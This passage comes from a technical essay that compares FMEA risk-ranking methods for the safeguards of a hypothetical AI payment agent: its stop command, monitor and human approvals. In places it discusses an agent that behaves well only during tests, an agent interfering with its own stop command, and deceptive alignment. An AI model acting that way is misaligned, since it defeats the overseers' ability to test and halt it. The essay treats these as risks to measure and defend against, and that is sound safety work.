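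A second route, such as a switch at the bank that blocks the agent's account, makes a failed stop less likely. If either route is enough and staff test both on the same day, a stop fails only when both have faults. Averaging (λt)² over the year gives a failure probability of (λT)²/3, or 0.0033, which agrees with the general formula for redundant equipment in NTNU's *Calculation of System Reliability Metrics*. Squaring the single-route figure of 0.05 gives 0.0025, which is too low because both routes are least reliable at the same time, just before the yearly test.

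The two routes may also share faults, such as an expired password that both rely on. If c is the share of faults that disable both at once, the formula becomes:

(1 − c)² × (λT)² / 3 + c × λT / 2

Engineers usually write β for c, but β already has another meaning in the criticality formula. With c at 10 per cent, the result is 0.0027 + 0.005, or about 0.0077. Shared faults make up a tenth of all faults but about two thirds of the remaining risk. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derives such shares for petroleum-industry safety equipment from operating experience. No comparable record exists for the stop routes of AI agents, so the 10 per cent is an assumption.

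Tests are rarely perfect either. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* splits hidden faults into those that a test can reveal and those that it always misses, which stay until the equipment is replaced. If p is the share that the test reveals and L the equipment's lifetime, the formula for one route is:

p × λT / 2 + (1 − p) × λL / 2

| Arrangement, with λ = 0.1 a year | Average probability of failure on demand |
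|---|---|
| One route, yearly tests | 0.05 |
| One route, monthly tests | 0.0042 |
| One route, monthly tests that miss a fifth of faults, five-year life | 0.053 |
| Two routes, yearly tests on the same day, no shared faults | 0.0033 |
| Two routes, yearly tests six months apart, no shared faults | 0.0021 |
| Two routes, yearly tests on the same day, a tenth of faults shared | 0.0077 |

The third row is the most worrying for the invoice company. A monthly test that misses a fifth of the faults, such as one that ignores the bank's queue, leaves the stop command slightly less reliable than a complete yearly test does.

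Adding a second device helps only if either one can do the job alone. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (61508 Association, 2024), which sets out the formulas of an international standard for electronic safety systems, also covers the case where both devices have to work. The probability of failure then roughly doubles, to 0.10 in this example. Much of the shutdown function similarly depends on several steps all working. Halting the copies and cancelling the queued payments are both necessary, so the chances of failure add up across the steps.

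The standard's full formulas also include the time a known fault waits for repair. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, this matters only if the protected equipment keeps running in the meantime. The company could remove that part of the risk by not letting the agent run while its stop command is known to be broken.

### When the fault responds to the safeguard

These calculations treat faults as accidents. A corroded relay behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, so a test on any given day fairly represents its condition. An AI agent, or a criminal who has taken control of one, may be able to tell a test from a real stop and behave well during the test. For that kind of fault, p is zero, and testing every hour would be no better than testing once a year.

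The timing of the demand may not be random either. A thief who can disable the stop command will do so just before stealing the money, so the chance that it fails when needed could be close to 1 even if it works 364 days of the year. The same thief would probably try to disable both routes, which would make the shared fraction c much larger than it would be for ordinary breakdowns.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) illustrate this problem in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* with an AI model that detects phishing attacks. A simple risk model might treat each attack as an independent trial, but attackers use what they learn from their first hundred failures to design the next attempt. The risk model would therefore underestimate the chance that an attack eventually succeeds.

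The formula λT/2 is sound for network faults, expired passwords and outdated addresses. But software, unlike a relay, doesn't wear out. Most of its faults arrive with an update, so testing after every update may be more useful than testing monthly. For fraud or an agent that resists, the formula gives at best a lower limit on the probability of failure.

### Detection: before release and in operation

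Detection also combines two abilities, and a company can be good at one and poor at the other. The first is finding weaknesses in the stop command through testing, before the company puts the agent to work. The second is noticing, once the agent is running, that a command that used to work has failed, ideally before anyone needs it again.

In the car industry's handbook, the detection score for a pre-release test depends partly on how well established the test is. A correction sheet from AIAG (2020) gives a new, unproven test method a detection score of 7. Most tests of AI safeguards are new, so by that standard a team could seldom claim a score much better than 7, however thorough the test looks.

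Accendo Reliability's *Example of In-service Detection Scale* (2018) scores faults in operation from 1 to 10 according to the kind of check that can detect them. Continuous automatic checks score from 1 to 3, planned periodic checks from 4 to 7, and unplanned tests or inspections 8 or 9. A failure that nobody can detect in service scores 10. The invoice team's scale is a coarser version of this one.

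| Detection | Finding a weakness before release | Finding a latent failure before the next demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A proven test always reveals it | An automatic check reveals it at once |
| 3 | A proven test usually reveals it | An automatic check probably reveals it |
| 5 | A rehearsal for this particular failure probably reveals it | A planned test or review probably reveals it |
| 7 | Only a new, unproven test exists | A planned review might reveal it but could easily miss it |
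| 10 | No known test reveals it | Nothing reveals it before the harm, and perhaps not even then |

Only detection after release should go into the risk priority number. If testers find a weakness before release and someone repairs it, the function will fail less often, and the occurrence score already reflects that improvement.

Regular tests can cause a similar double count. If the team calculates occurrence from λT/2, it has already counted the monthly tests, so the detection score should depend on whatever else would reveal the fault. For the stop command, this might be a short signal that a program sends to every copy each minute and that each copy has to answer.

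### The handbook's supplement for monitoring and response

The 2019 AIAG and VDA handbook includes a supplement, FMEA-MSR (monitoring and system response), for products that monitor themselves for faults. According to Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs*, an ordinary design FMEA covers how the designers might catch a fault, whereas the supplement covers what happens when a fault occurs while the customer is using the product. It keeps severity but replaces occurrence with frequency (F) and detection with monitoring (M). Frequency rates how often the fault arises in use. Monitoring rates whether the system or its user detects the fault and responds in time to keep the product safe.

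AIAG's correction sheet defines "in time" by the fault tolerant time interval, which is the minimum time between a fault and the hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The handbook's first printing wrongly gave the maximum time and called it the fault handling time interval, which in the corrected text means the time that monitoring and response take. Under the corrected rule, a response that takes longer than the fault tolerant time interval scores M = 10, the same as having no monitoring.

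The bank pays the invoice agent's queue at four in the afternoon, so a forged invoice that enters at nine in the morning leaves seven hours to catch it, but one that enters at 3:50 leaves only ten minutes. A monitor that takes half an hour to check an invoice therefore looks fast if the team uses the maximum time available, but scores 10 for detection if the team uses the minimum, however accurate it is.

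At the other end of the scale, when M = 1, the analyst uses the severity of the reduced effect. Ansys has built this rule into its FMEA software. If the monitor and the clerk were practically certain to hold every forgery in time, the team would score the severity of a held payment instead of a theft.

The supplement's scores match the two frequencies in the invoice team's occurrence column fairly well. If the fault is "the agent prepares a harmful payment", F is the rate of demands on the safeguards, and M covers everything the safeguards do in response. But M is a single score for the whole chain. An M of 2 would mean that the monitor seldom misses a forgery, the alert arrives before four o'clock, and the clerk reads it. A team needs the detailed worksheet to check whether all three are true.

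FMEA-MSR is still in use. SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2021) includes it, and VDA's (2025) guide to risk analysis lists it as a separate method. The guide also lists FMEDA, a related but more quantitative method. Analysts using FMEDA draw on databases of component failures to estimate failure rates and the share of faults that automatic checks will catch. FMEDA would be hard to apply to the invoice agent without such data.

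### Scores for the six failure modes

The scores below are illustrative. They are for a hypothetical company that makes 400 payments a day, receives about twelve forged invoices a year, and needs to stop its agent once every two years.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The stop command reaches no copy of the agent | 10: payments continue with no clear limit | 2: monthly tests put failure near 1 in 240 | 3: the signal each minute would probably show a dead connection | 60 |
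| 2. The agent halts but queued payments go out | 7: some money may be gone for good, but no more than the queue held | 6: the procedure ends at the agent, and staff forget the queue in perhaps 1 stop in 5 | 4: a quarterly rehearsal with test payments would very probably show it | 168 |
| 3. The clerk approves held payments unread | 7: the company pays a forgery, but the monitor's flag helps staff to trace it | 7: she lets through perhaps a third of the forgeries held | 6: a manager samples approvals each month, but a careless approval can look like a quick one | 294 |
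| 4. The monitor misses a harmful payment | 8: the company pays a forgery with no flag on it, so the thief can try again | 4: the monitor misses perhaps 1 forgery in 30 | 8: planted forgeries test only for known tricks, and otherwise a supplier complains weeks later | 256 |
| 5. False alarms hold valid payments | 4: many suppliers wait a few days, but nobody loses money for good | 5: the monitor holds about 1 genuine payment in 10 | 5: a monthly count of holds would probably show the problem | 100 |
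| 6. Someone stops the agent without cause | 3: payments go out a day late | 4: perhaps 1 monthly test in 30 goes to the live system by mistake | 2: people soon notice that payments have stopped, except on a quiet morning | 24 |

The clerk's unread approvals rank highest, followed by the monitor's misses. The failed stop command ranks second from the bottom despite its severity of 10. The product of three such scores is a doubtful basis for deciding what the company fixes first, and the individual scores raise some problems even before they are multiplied.

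Mode 1 gets a 10 for severity because the scoring leaves out other safeguards. If the stop command reaches no copy of the agent, somebody could still cancel the agent's bank login, and a team that counted on this might give a 7. Either choice is defensible as long as the team writes it down and applies it to every row.

The same row also combines causes that behave differently. Its occurrence and detection scores are reasonable for a network fault but not for an agent interfering with the channel, because an agent that can block the stop command can probably also answer the signal each minute. Detection might then be 9, which would raise the RPN to 180 even if occurrence stayed at 2, and no calculation with λ and T supports a 2 for interference. The team should split the row by cause and leave the occurrence score for interference open until it has experimental evidence.

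The occurrence scores for the two monitor failures also show why the number of occasions needs its own column. A score of 4 for missed forgeries means about one miss every two and a half years, since there are only twelve forgeries a year, while a score of 5 for false alarms means forty a day. The clerk would therefore see more than 800 false alarms for every forgery the monitor holds, which helps explain the score of 7 for mode 3. A more accurate monitor might improve both occurrence scores.

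Monthly tests lower the occurrence score for mode 1 to 2, but each test is another chance to send the command to the live system by mistake. If one test in 30 went wrong this way, the company would lose a day's payments every two and a half years with monthly tests, compared with once in 30 years with yearly tests.

A real team should replace these guesses with measured rates wherever the conditions are similar.

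### Published scoring schemes for AI

Borrowing a scale already tried on AI would save work. Several groups have published schemes since 2025, but none has anchors for shutdown, override and monitoring.

The template from Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries, stays closest to the traditional worksheet. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, divides the building of a machine-learning model into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback, and lists failure modes, causes and good practices for each. It leaves severity, occurrence, detection and the RPN unchanged from standard practice, so a team still has to decide what a score of 6 means for a badly trained model. It also leaves a worked demonstration of the method's benefits to future work. The template could help the invoice company find causes of mode 4, such as a monitor that learned from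 unrepresentative invoices, but it covers how people build a model and includes little about how they stop one.

Other schemes give ratings in words. Touzet and colleagues include a worked entry on deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. They attribute this to training that rewards outputs which trick human reviewers. They rate severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but non-zero, and detection as extremely low, because such deception is by definition not obvious.

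These words are easy to convert to the wrong number. "Extremely low" detection is a 10 on the usual scale, but someone in a hurry might enter a 1. Occurrence is even harder to convert, because "low but non-zero" could be 1, 2 or 3. With severity and detection both at 10, the RPN could therefore be 100, 200 or 300, and the lowest of these equals the score for the invoice monitor's false alarms. Touzet and colleagues use the entry to argue that the risk deserves further measurement. The entry supports that argument, but it contains no evidence about how common deceptive alignment is.

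In their September 2026 survey, Syed and colleagues rate twelve agent failures, five as critical and seven as high, and describe the ratings as illustrative and unvalidated. Because no failure is rated below high, the list is of limited use for deciding what to fix first. Their separate classification of uses may be more helpful, but it also needs checking against the actual case. For example, it places managing financial accounts in a tier where harm is significant but recoverable, although a payment to a thief often cannot be recovered.

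The scheme with the most testing behind it comes from Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*. They sort the findings of monitors so that people look only at the serious ones, and define risk as a combination of severity, probability and exposure, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. Severity has four levels, which they adapted from a US military standard:

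- catastrophic: the failure undermines the whole process, and automatic processing has to halt
- critical: results are materially wrong, and a person has to review them before anyone relies on them
- marginal: results are worse but usable, and periodic samples are enough
- negligible: the system deals with the failure itself, or it can wait

These levels are attractive because each is tied to a response, and the invoice team could add a similar column to its severity scale. Leaving detection out makes some sense because the scheme sorts failures a monitor has already found, but this also means it can't score a forgery the monitor missed.

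Boston and colleagues tried the scheme on 220 runs of an early-stage agent that checked invoices, bank statements and other invented company documents. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, and the scheme sent 243 of them to people. The test used severity alone, because the researchers had no realistic way to estimate probability or exposure. Each monitor had a severity level before the test began, so the sorting mostly followed those levels. Of the 243 findings, 220 came from a quirk of the simulation, which counted hidden computer files as missing documents. The researchers had also planted an error in 100 of the runs, but the monitors' findings looked the same with the errors as without them. The test shows that fixed rules can reduce the number of findings people have to review, but not that the remaining findings are the ones that matter.

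Karim and colleagues use the most quantitative method. They multiply the frequency of the threat, how easily it can reach the system, how easily it can succeed, severity, and how far the damage spreads, then divide the product by the effectiveness of the controls. They define effectiveness as the probability of catastrophe without the controls divided by the probability with them. In their warehouse robot example, the controls reduce the probability from about 77 per cent to 51 per cent, so their effectiveness is about 1.5.

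This ratio would be useful in the invoice worksheet because it measures the safeguards' combined effect. With the illustrative figures, the monitor misses one forgery in 30 and the clerk approves a third of those it catches, so about 36 per cent of forgeries get paid. If all of them would get paid without the safeguards, the effectiveness is about 2.8, which is poor given how few forgeries the monitor misses. Most of the loss comes from the clerk approving without reading.

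The final scores are harder to use. The robot's residual risk score is 2,563,283, but it depends on assumed inputs. Karim and colleagues say such scores are suitable only for comparison and do not represent money or physical damage.

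## Why multiplying the scores misleads, and what can replace the product

The invoice company should follow the order of its risk priority numbers (RPNs) only if the product of three scores is meaningful. The table sorts the six failure modes by RPN and gives the sum of each mode's scores.

| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unread approvals (mode 3) | 7 | 7 | 6 | 294 | 20 |
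| Missed forgeries (mode 4) | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 | 20 |
| Queued payments go out after a stop (mode 2) | 7 | 6 | 4 | 168 | 17 |
| False alarms (mode 5) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 14 |
| Failed stop (mode 1) | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 | 15 |
| Needless stop (mode 6) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 | 9 |

### Scores give order but not distance

A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Such scores are ordinal, meaning that they show order but not the size of the gaps, like finishing places in a race. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, object that the RPN treats these scores as quantities.

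Wheeler's *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011) explains that multiplying numbers makes sense only if the steps between them are equal and zero means none of the quantity being measured. Weights and distances meet both conditions. Temperatures in Celsius have equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Severity scores meet neither condition, and Wheeler calls their product nonsense.

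On the company's occurrence scale, a failure that moves from 3 (about one in 100) to 5 (about one in 10) becomes ten times as frequent, but its RPN rises by only two thirds.

Since only the order matters, the team could replace the numbers on a scale with any others in the same order. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, criticises a draft security standard that multiplied likelihood by impact, and asks what B × C would mean if the levels had letters instead of numbers. Using different numbers can change the ranking. Suppose the team writes 20 instead of 10 beside the worst severity description. The descriptions, their order and the company itself stay the same, but the failed stop now has an RPN of 120 and moves above the false alarms. Teams have this kind of freedom in practice, because they typically adapt the labels and criteria to their own product, according to HBK's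 *Examining Risk Priority Numbers in FMEA*.

### Gaps, ties and uneven steps

Wheeler points out that the RPN can take only 120 values, although it looks like a measurement on a scale with 1,000 steps. The highest value is 1,000 and the next is 900. An appendix to *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) adds that 17 is also impossible, because it is a prime number larger than 10. Most of the possible values are at the low end, which makes an RPN hard to interpret. For example, Wheeler calculates that an RPN of 360 is higher than the RPN of 862 of the 1,000 possible combinations of scores, though it sounds moderate on a scale of 1,000.

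Very different failures can also tie. Twenty-four combinations of scores give 60, the RPN of the failed stop. One of them is S = 1, O = 6, D = 10, which at the invoice company would mean that about one payment in five waits ten minutes and nobody ever notices. In Franceschini and Galetto's example, scores of 8, 1 and 1 tie with 2, 2 and 2. Braband describes realistic scenarios that have the same product but actual risks that differ by a factor of almost a thousand. In their joint handbook, AIAG and VDA (2019) gave ties as a reason for abandoning the RPN, using the combinations that give 80 as an example.

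The effect of an extra point on one score depends on the other two scores. An extra point of severity adds 42 to the RPN of the unread approvals (7 × 6) but 6 to the RPN of the failed stop (2 × 3). Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019) note in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers in Failure Modes, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* that an extra point of severity adds 64 when occurrence and detection are both 8. So severity affects the RPN least when a disaster is rare and easy to notice, even though severity is the main reason to worry about such a disaster.

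Bowles lists the same flaws, including ordinal scores and uneven sensitivity, in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005).

### Why the failed stop may be the greater risk

Multiplication would make sense if the team multiplied real quantities, such as the money at stake and the probability of losing it. The scores behave more like logarithms of those quantities, since each extra point tends to mean several times more of something. To multiply quantities, one adds their logarithms. Suppose that one point on every scale stands for the same factor k. Then:

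risk ∝ k^S × k^O × k^D = k^(S + O + D)

The scores of the failed stop add up to 15 and those of the false alarms to 14, so the failed stop has k times the risk. If k = 3, its six extra points of severity raise its relative risk by a factor of 729, while the false alarms' three extra points of occurrence and two of detection reduce it by a factor of 243. The failed stop therefore has three times the risk of the false alarms, but its RPN is only 60, compared with 100 for the false alarms.

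If the company acted only on RPNs of 100 or more, it would work on the false alarms and ignore the stop command. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) reports that some customers in industry impose such thresholds. In a manual for machinery, AIAG (2012) advised against them. Thresholds are also easy to evade. If someone lowers the detection score of the false alarms from 5 to 4, the RPN falls to 80 and the company no longer has to act on them.

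Ciani and colleagues explain that the 2018 edition of the international standard IEC 60812 includes the sum as an alternative to the product for logarithmic scales. Ranked by the sum, the unread approvals and the missed forgeries tie for first, followed by the queued payments, the failed stop, the false alarms and the needless stop.

The sum's main weakness is that it produces many ties. It has only 28 possible values, and as many as 75 combinations of scores can share one value. When Ciani and colleagues applied it to ten failures in a train's heating and air-conditioning system, three tied at 21.

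The assumption of a single k is also fragile. On the company's occurrence scale, one point represents a factor of about 3 at the lower end but less than 2 at the upper end. If a point of severity only doubled the harm while the other points still tripled the risk, the false alarms would be the greater risk, by a factor of nearly four. The comparison also covers only one use of each function, although the monitor judges 400 payments a day and someone needs to stop the agent only once every two years.

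### One monitor can lower several detection scores

The RPN also treats the rows of the worksheet as separate, which they often aren't. Suppose the company buys a second monitor that checks the bank's queue against its orders and warns a manager before four o'clock. It could reveal payments still queued after a stop, forgeries the clerk approved, and forgeries the first monitor missed. If the team lowers all three detection scores to 2, the RPNs fall to 84, 98 and 64. The false alarms would then be the only failure mode to reach a threshold of 100.

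All three improvements depend on one program, the second monitor. If it crashes, the three detection scores get worse together, so the team should give it its own row, with a severity that reflects everything relying on it.

The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) describes a similar dependence in clinics that treat cancer with proton beams. Before treating a patient, staff often deliver the planned treatment to a measuring device. This one measurement checks the dose calculation, the transfer of data to the machine and the machine's ability to deliver the dose. A clinic that drops it weakens its checks on all three, and may have to test the machine more often. The PTCOG report also warns that recalculating the dose in the same planning software is too similar to the original calculation to be an independent check.

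Occurrence scores can also depend on one another. False alarms encourage unread approvals, so the company might be right to address false alarms, with an RPN of 100, before unread approvals, with an RPN of 294. No formula that scores each row separately can account for this dependence.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects to including detection at all, because a better chance of noticing a hazard can greatly lower the RPN without making the hazard any smaller. This objection applies only partly to safeguards. If staff discover a broken stop command before anyone needs it, they can repair it and reduce the risk. Discovering a forgery after the bank has paid reduces the risk much less.

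### How far the defence of the RPN holds

The arguments for keeping the RPN are mostly reasons to hold the discussion and write down the scores, and a team can do both without multiplying anything. The RPN takes seconds to calculate and anyone can understand it, which is probably why companies still use it worldwide, as de Sá suggested in *A new risk prioritization model for reliability assessment in design phase* (2017). Several readers defended it in comments under Wheeler's column. One complained that people argue too much about scoring and too little about whether they have defined the failures, causes and controls properly. Another uses the RPN as a baseline for tracking improvements and also looks at the separate scores. Wheeler accepts that an FMEA before production is better than doing nothing.

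A better argument for the RPN is that it always ranks clear cases correctly, although any other sensible rule does too. A case is clear if one failure scores at least as high as another on every scale and higher on at least one. For example, the unread approvals are worse than the false alarms in this sense.

Only six of the 15 possible pairs of failure modes are clear in this sense, and none of the six includes the failed stop. In the other nine, which mode ranks higher depends on how much weight severity should get relative to occurrence or detection. The product and the sum agree on seven of those nine. They rank the false alarms and the failed stop in opposite orders, and the product separates the two modes that tie for first place in the sum. The RPN's order is therefore far from random, but the one pair it reverses relative to the sum includes the failed stop, the only failure with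 a severity of 10.

Ciani and colleagues offer some evidence in the RPN's favour. They ranked their ten train failures by five formulas, and all five identified the same failure as most critical, an electrical fault in a blower. They considered the RPN's order the most reasonable overall, but they based this on engineering judgement and did not compare the order with the failures' later consequences. The agreement between the formulas suggests that teams can use the RPN to find a failure that is clearly the most critical, as long as someone also reads every row with a high severity.

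### Severity first

Wheeler replaces the product with a ranking by severity, using occurrence to break ties and detection to break any that remain. The order becomes failed stop, missed forgeries, unread approvals, queued payments, false alarms and needless stop. This rule uses only the order of the scores, so renumbering a scale without reordering it cannot change the result.

The rule's weakness is that a small difference in severity outweighs any difference in the other two scores. One of Wheeler's readers asked whether a failure scored 7, 9 and 9 is really a smaller risk than one scored 8, 1 and 1, as the rule implies. If each extra point triples the risk, the first failure carries more than 14 million times the risk of the second.

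The order also depends on how the team assigns severity. If the team had assumed someone would cancel the agent's bank login, and so given the failed stop a 7 instead of a 10, that failure would have dropped from first place to fourth.

Another reader's milder version avoids some of this by sorting failures into three severity classes (9 to 10, 4 to 8, and 1 to 3) and using the RPN only within each class. The failed stop still comes first, but the unread approvals move ahead of the missed forgeries. Quality Digest (2020) reports a similar safeguard in the car industry, whose earlier manual required attention to any severity of 9 or 10, whatever the RPN.

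### The Action Priority table

The 2019 handbook replaces the RPN with the Action Priority, which the team finds by looking up its three scores in a table. The priority is high, medium or low. If it is high, the team must either improve the controls or record why the present ones are adequate. The handbook recommends doing this for a medium priority and makes it optional for a low one.

This table gives high priority to the unread approvals, the missed forgeries and the queued payments, and low priority to the false alarms, the needless stop and the failed stop. *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities* (Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the relevant rows. When severity is 9 or 10 and occurrence is 2 or 3, the priority is low for a detection score of 4 or less, medium for 5 or 6, and high for 7 or more. The handbook recommends that managers review failures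 with a severity of 9 or 10 only if the priority is high or medium. A team could therefore write "no further action required" beside the failed stop, which the older rule would not have allowed.

The result changes if the team splits the row by cause. Interference by the agent, with a detection score of 9, would have a high priority even with an occurrence of 2, so the low rating holds only for ordinary faults.

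In *Improvement of the Risk Assessment System Based on the FMEA Action Priority Method* (2024), Panyukov, Nenashev and colleagues find that a failure with an RPN of 54 can have high priority while one with 210 has low priority, because severity gets extra weight. They estimate that detection counts about half as much as occurrence and a quarter as much as severity. They also criticise the Action Priority table as uneven, since 62 of its 100 cells are low and detection has fewer levels than the other scales, and they propose two symmetrical versions.

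Switching to the table need not create more work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and found that acting on every high or medium priority required about as many actions as an RPN threshold of 100. Acting only on high priorities required fewer. Simulated combinations are only a rough guide to real worksheets, because people tend to avoid very high and very low scores.

### The criticality matrix

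A criticality matrix plots severity against occurrence on a grid. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)* gives an example with five levels on each side. Each cell is acceptable, unacceptable, or in a middle zone where the team should make the risk as low as reasonably possible. If the invoice team halves its scores and rounds up to fit this grid, the unread approvals and the queued payments are unacceptable. The other four failures fall in the middle zone, where the failed stop has the same rating as the needless one. The missed forgeries are the hardest of the six to notice, but they drop to the middle zone partly because the matrix leaves out detection.

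Anthony Cox published the best-known mathematical criticism of risk matrices in 2008. He showed that some typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. These matrices can also give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

Krisper repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from a US military safety standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The small leak gets a medium rating because each spill is negligible, and the large one gets a high rating. But the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

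Errors become more likely when frequent failures tend to be mild and severe ones rare. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), this pattern is quite common, and choosing at random can then be better than using the matrix. Suppose likelihood and harm both run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides each at 0.5, and risk is likelihood times harm. A failure with a likelihood of 0.6 and a harm of 0.15 has a risk of 0.09 but gets a medium rating, because one value is in the upper half. A failure with a likelihood of 0.4 and a harm of 0.35 has a risk of 0.14 but gets a low rating. If likelihood and harm always add up to 0.75, as they do here, every failure rated medium has a lower risk than every failure rated low. The matrix would then always be wrong about which of two failures with different ratings is the greater risk, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

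This is an extreme case, and the company's six failures follow the pattern only weakly. But the pattern does matter for pairs like the false alarms and the failed stop.

### Military criticality numbers

The military formula, C = β × α × λ × t, replaces scores with an estimate of how many harmful failures to expect. For the failed stop, λ is 0.1 hidden faults a year and t is one year. All of these faults block the command, so α is 1. β is the chance that somebody needs the stop command while a fault is present. With monthly tests, a fault lasts half a month on average, and somebody needs the command once every 24 months, so β is about 0.5 × 1/24, or 0.021. Multiplying the four values gives about 0.002 failed stops a year, or one in 480 years.

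The other five failures don't come from parts that break at a steady rate, but the team can multiply the number of occasions by the share that go wrong:

| Failure mode | Expected number a year |
|---|---|
| False alarms | 10,000 |
| Unread approvals of forgeries | 3.9 |
| Missed forgeries | 0.4 |
| Needless stops | 0.4 |
| Queued payments go out after a stop | 0.1 |
| Failed stops | 0.002 |

These numbers count events and don't measure harm, so it makes sense to compare them only within a class of similar severity. The failed stop is then the only failure in the top class, and the unread approvals have the highest number in the next.

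Criticality numbers have real units, so a team can check them against experience. But when the inputs are guesses, as here, the numbers look more reliable than they are. The estimate of one failed stop in 480 years covers only accidental faults, so it would be dangerous to give to a manager who also worries about an agent or a thief blocking the command.

### Expected loss with ranges

Expected loss includes the missing harm by multiplying how often a failure happens by what it costs each time. Krisper recommends giving each input a plausible range instead of a single score. For the invoice company, the ranges might be as follows.

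| Failure mode | Times a year | Loss each time ($) | Expected loss a year ($) | Middle of the range ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unread approvals | 2 to 6 | 5,000 to 50,000 | 10,000 to 300,000 | 55,000 |
| False alarms | 8,000 to 12,000 | 1 to 10 | 8,000 to 120,000 | 31,000 |
| Missed forgeries | 0.2 to 1 | 20,000 to 200,000 | 4,000 to 200,000 | 28,000 |
| Failed stop | 0.001 to 0.05 | 500,000 to 20 million | 500 to 1 million | 22,000 |
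| Queued payments go out | 0.05 to 0.2 | 10,000 to 200,000 | 500 to 40,000 | 4,500 |
| Needless stop | 0.2 to 0.8 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 200 to 8,000 | 1,300 |

The middle figure is the geometric mean of the lowest and highest, which suits ranges this wide. Detection has no column of its own because when staff notice a failure sooner, it happens less often or costs less.

The false alarms still rank above the failed stop, as they did by RPN, because the calculation counts every false alarm in a year. But the difference between $31,000 and $22,000 means very little when the failed stop's range reaches $1 million. If the company ranks by the top of each range, the failed stop comes first. Its range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how likely the agent or a thief is to block the command, and a single occurrence score of 2 doesn't show that uncertainty.

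The lowest and highest totals assume that both inputs reach their extremes together. Krisper's fuller method draws a random value from each range many thousands of times and plots the chance that losses will exceed any given amount. The company then compares this curve with what it is willing to risk. The comparison matters because an average treats a guaranteed loss of $1 million and a 5 per cent chance of losing $20 million as equal, although only the second might bankrupt the company.

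*Economic Impact Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Brennan, 2017) takes the idea further by ranking failures by how much a proposed fix would reduce their expected cost, leaving out fixes that cost more than they save. For the invoice company, this could move the queued payments from fifth place to first. Adding "cancel the bank's queue" to the stop procedure takes an afternoon and might prevent most of the loss, whereas a better monitor could cost more than the forgeries it catches.

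This approach requires putting a price on every consequence. That is easy enough for late fees but would be much harder at a hospital whose agent orders medicines. The ranges are also still guesses, although a wide range at least makes that clear.

### Fuzzy and multi-criteria methods

Fuzzy methods let a score belong partly to a category, so a severity of 7 might be half "high". Experts then write rules that connect the categories to a priority.

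Suppose the degree to which a score counts as high rises evenly from 0 at a score of 4 to 1 at a score of 10. The team's only rule is that priority is high if severity is high and either occurrence or detection is high. The team takes the smaller value for "and" and the larger for "or". The missed forgeries then get a priority of 0.67, the unread approvals 0.5 and the queued payments 0.33. The other three, including the failed stop, get 0. If the team adds a second rule that an extreme severity always means high priority, the failed stop rises to 1 and ranks first.

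Ciani and colleagues point out that a complete set may contain hundreds of rules, far more than anyone can realistically ask an expert to judge. They also find it contradictory to use fuzzy methods to counter subjective scoring and then rely on subjective rules.

Multi-criteria methods state how much each scale should matter. Franceschini and Galetto designed one that needs no arithmetic on ordinal scores. It gives each scale an importance level from 1 to 10. Less important scales get a higher minimum score, so a low score on one of them does little to lower a failure's ranking. The failure's overall rating is the lowest of its three adjusted scores.

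The method was tried on four failures of a cooling fan with RPNs of 108, 100, 50 and 42. When severity mattered much more than the other scales, the failure with the lowest RPN ranked first.

With importance levels of 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 6 for detection, the minimum scores are 1, 3 and 5. The invoice company's unread approvals get a rating of 6, and the queued payments get a 5. The missed forgeries and the false alarms tie at 4, and the failed stop and the needless stop tie at 3. Franceschini and Galetto break ties by counting how many of a failure's scores exceed its rating, but here both ties remain.

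This rule gives a high rating only to failures that score badly on every important scale. Franceschini and Galetto also suggest a version in which one bad score on an important scale is enough. That version ranks the failed stop first and the missed forgeries second. Both versions assume that, for example, a 7 for severity and a 7 for detection are equally dangerous, which ordinal scales can't establish.

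### Choosing when the rankings disagree

The failed stop comes first by some methods and last by another.

| Method | Unread approvals | Missed forgeries | Queued payments | False alarms | Failed stop | Needless stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPN | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Sum of scores | 1= | 1= | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Severity first | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Action Priority | High | High | High | Low | Low | Low |
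| Criticality matrix | Unacceptable | Middle | Unacceptable | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| Criticality number, all severities together | 2 | 3= | 5 | 1 | 6 | 3= |
| Expected loss, middle of range | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Expected loss, top of range | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Fuzzy, one rule | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4= | 4= | 4= |
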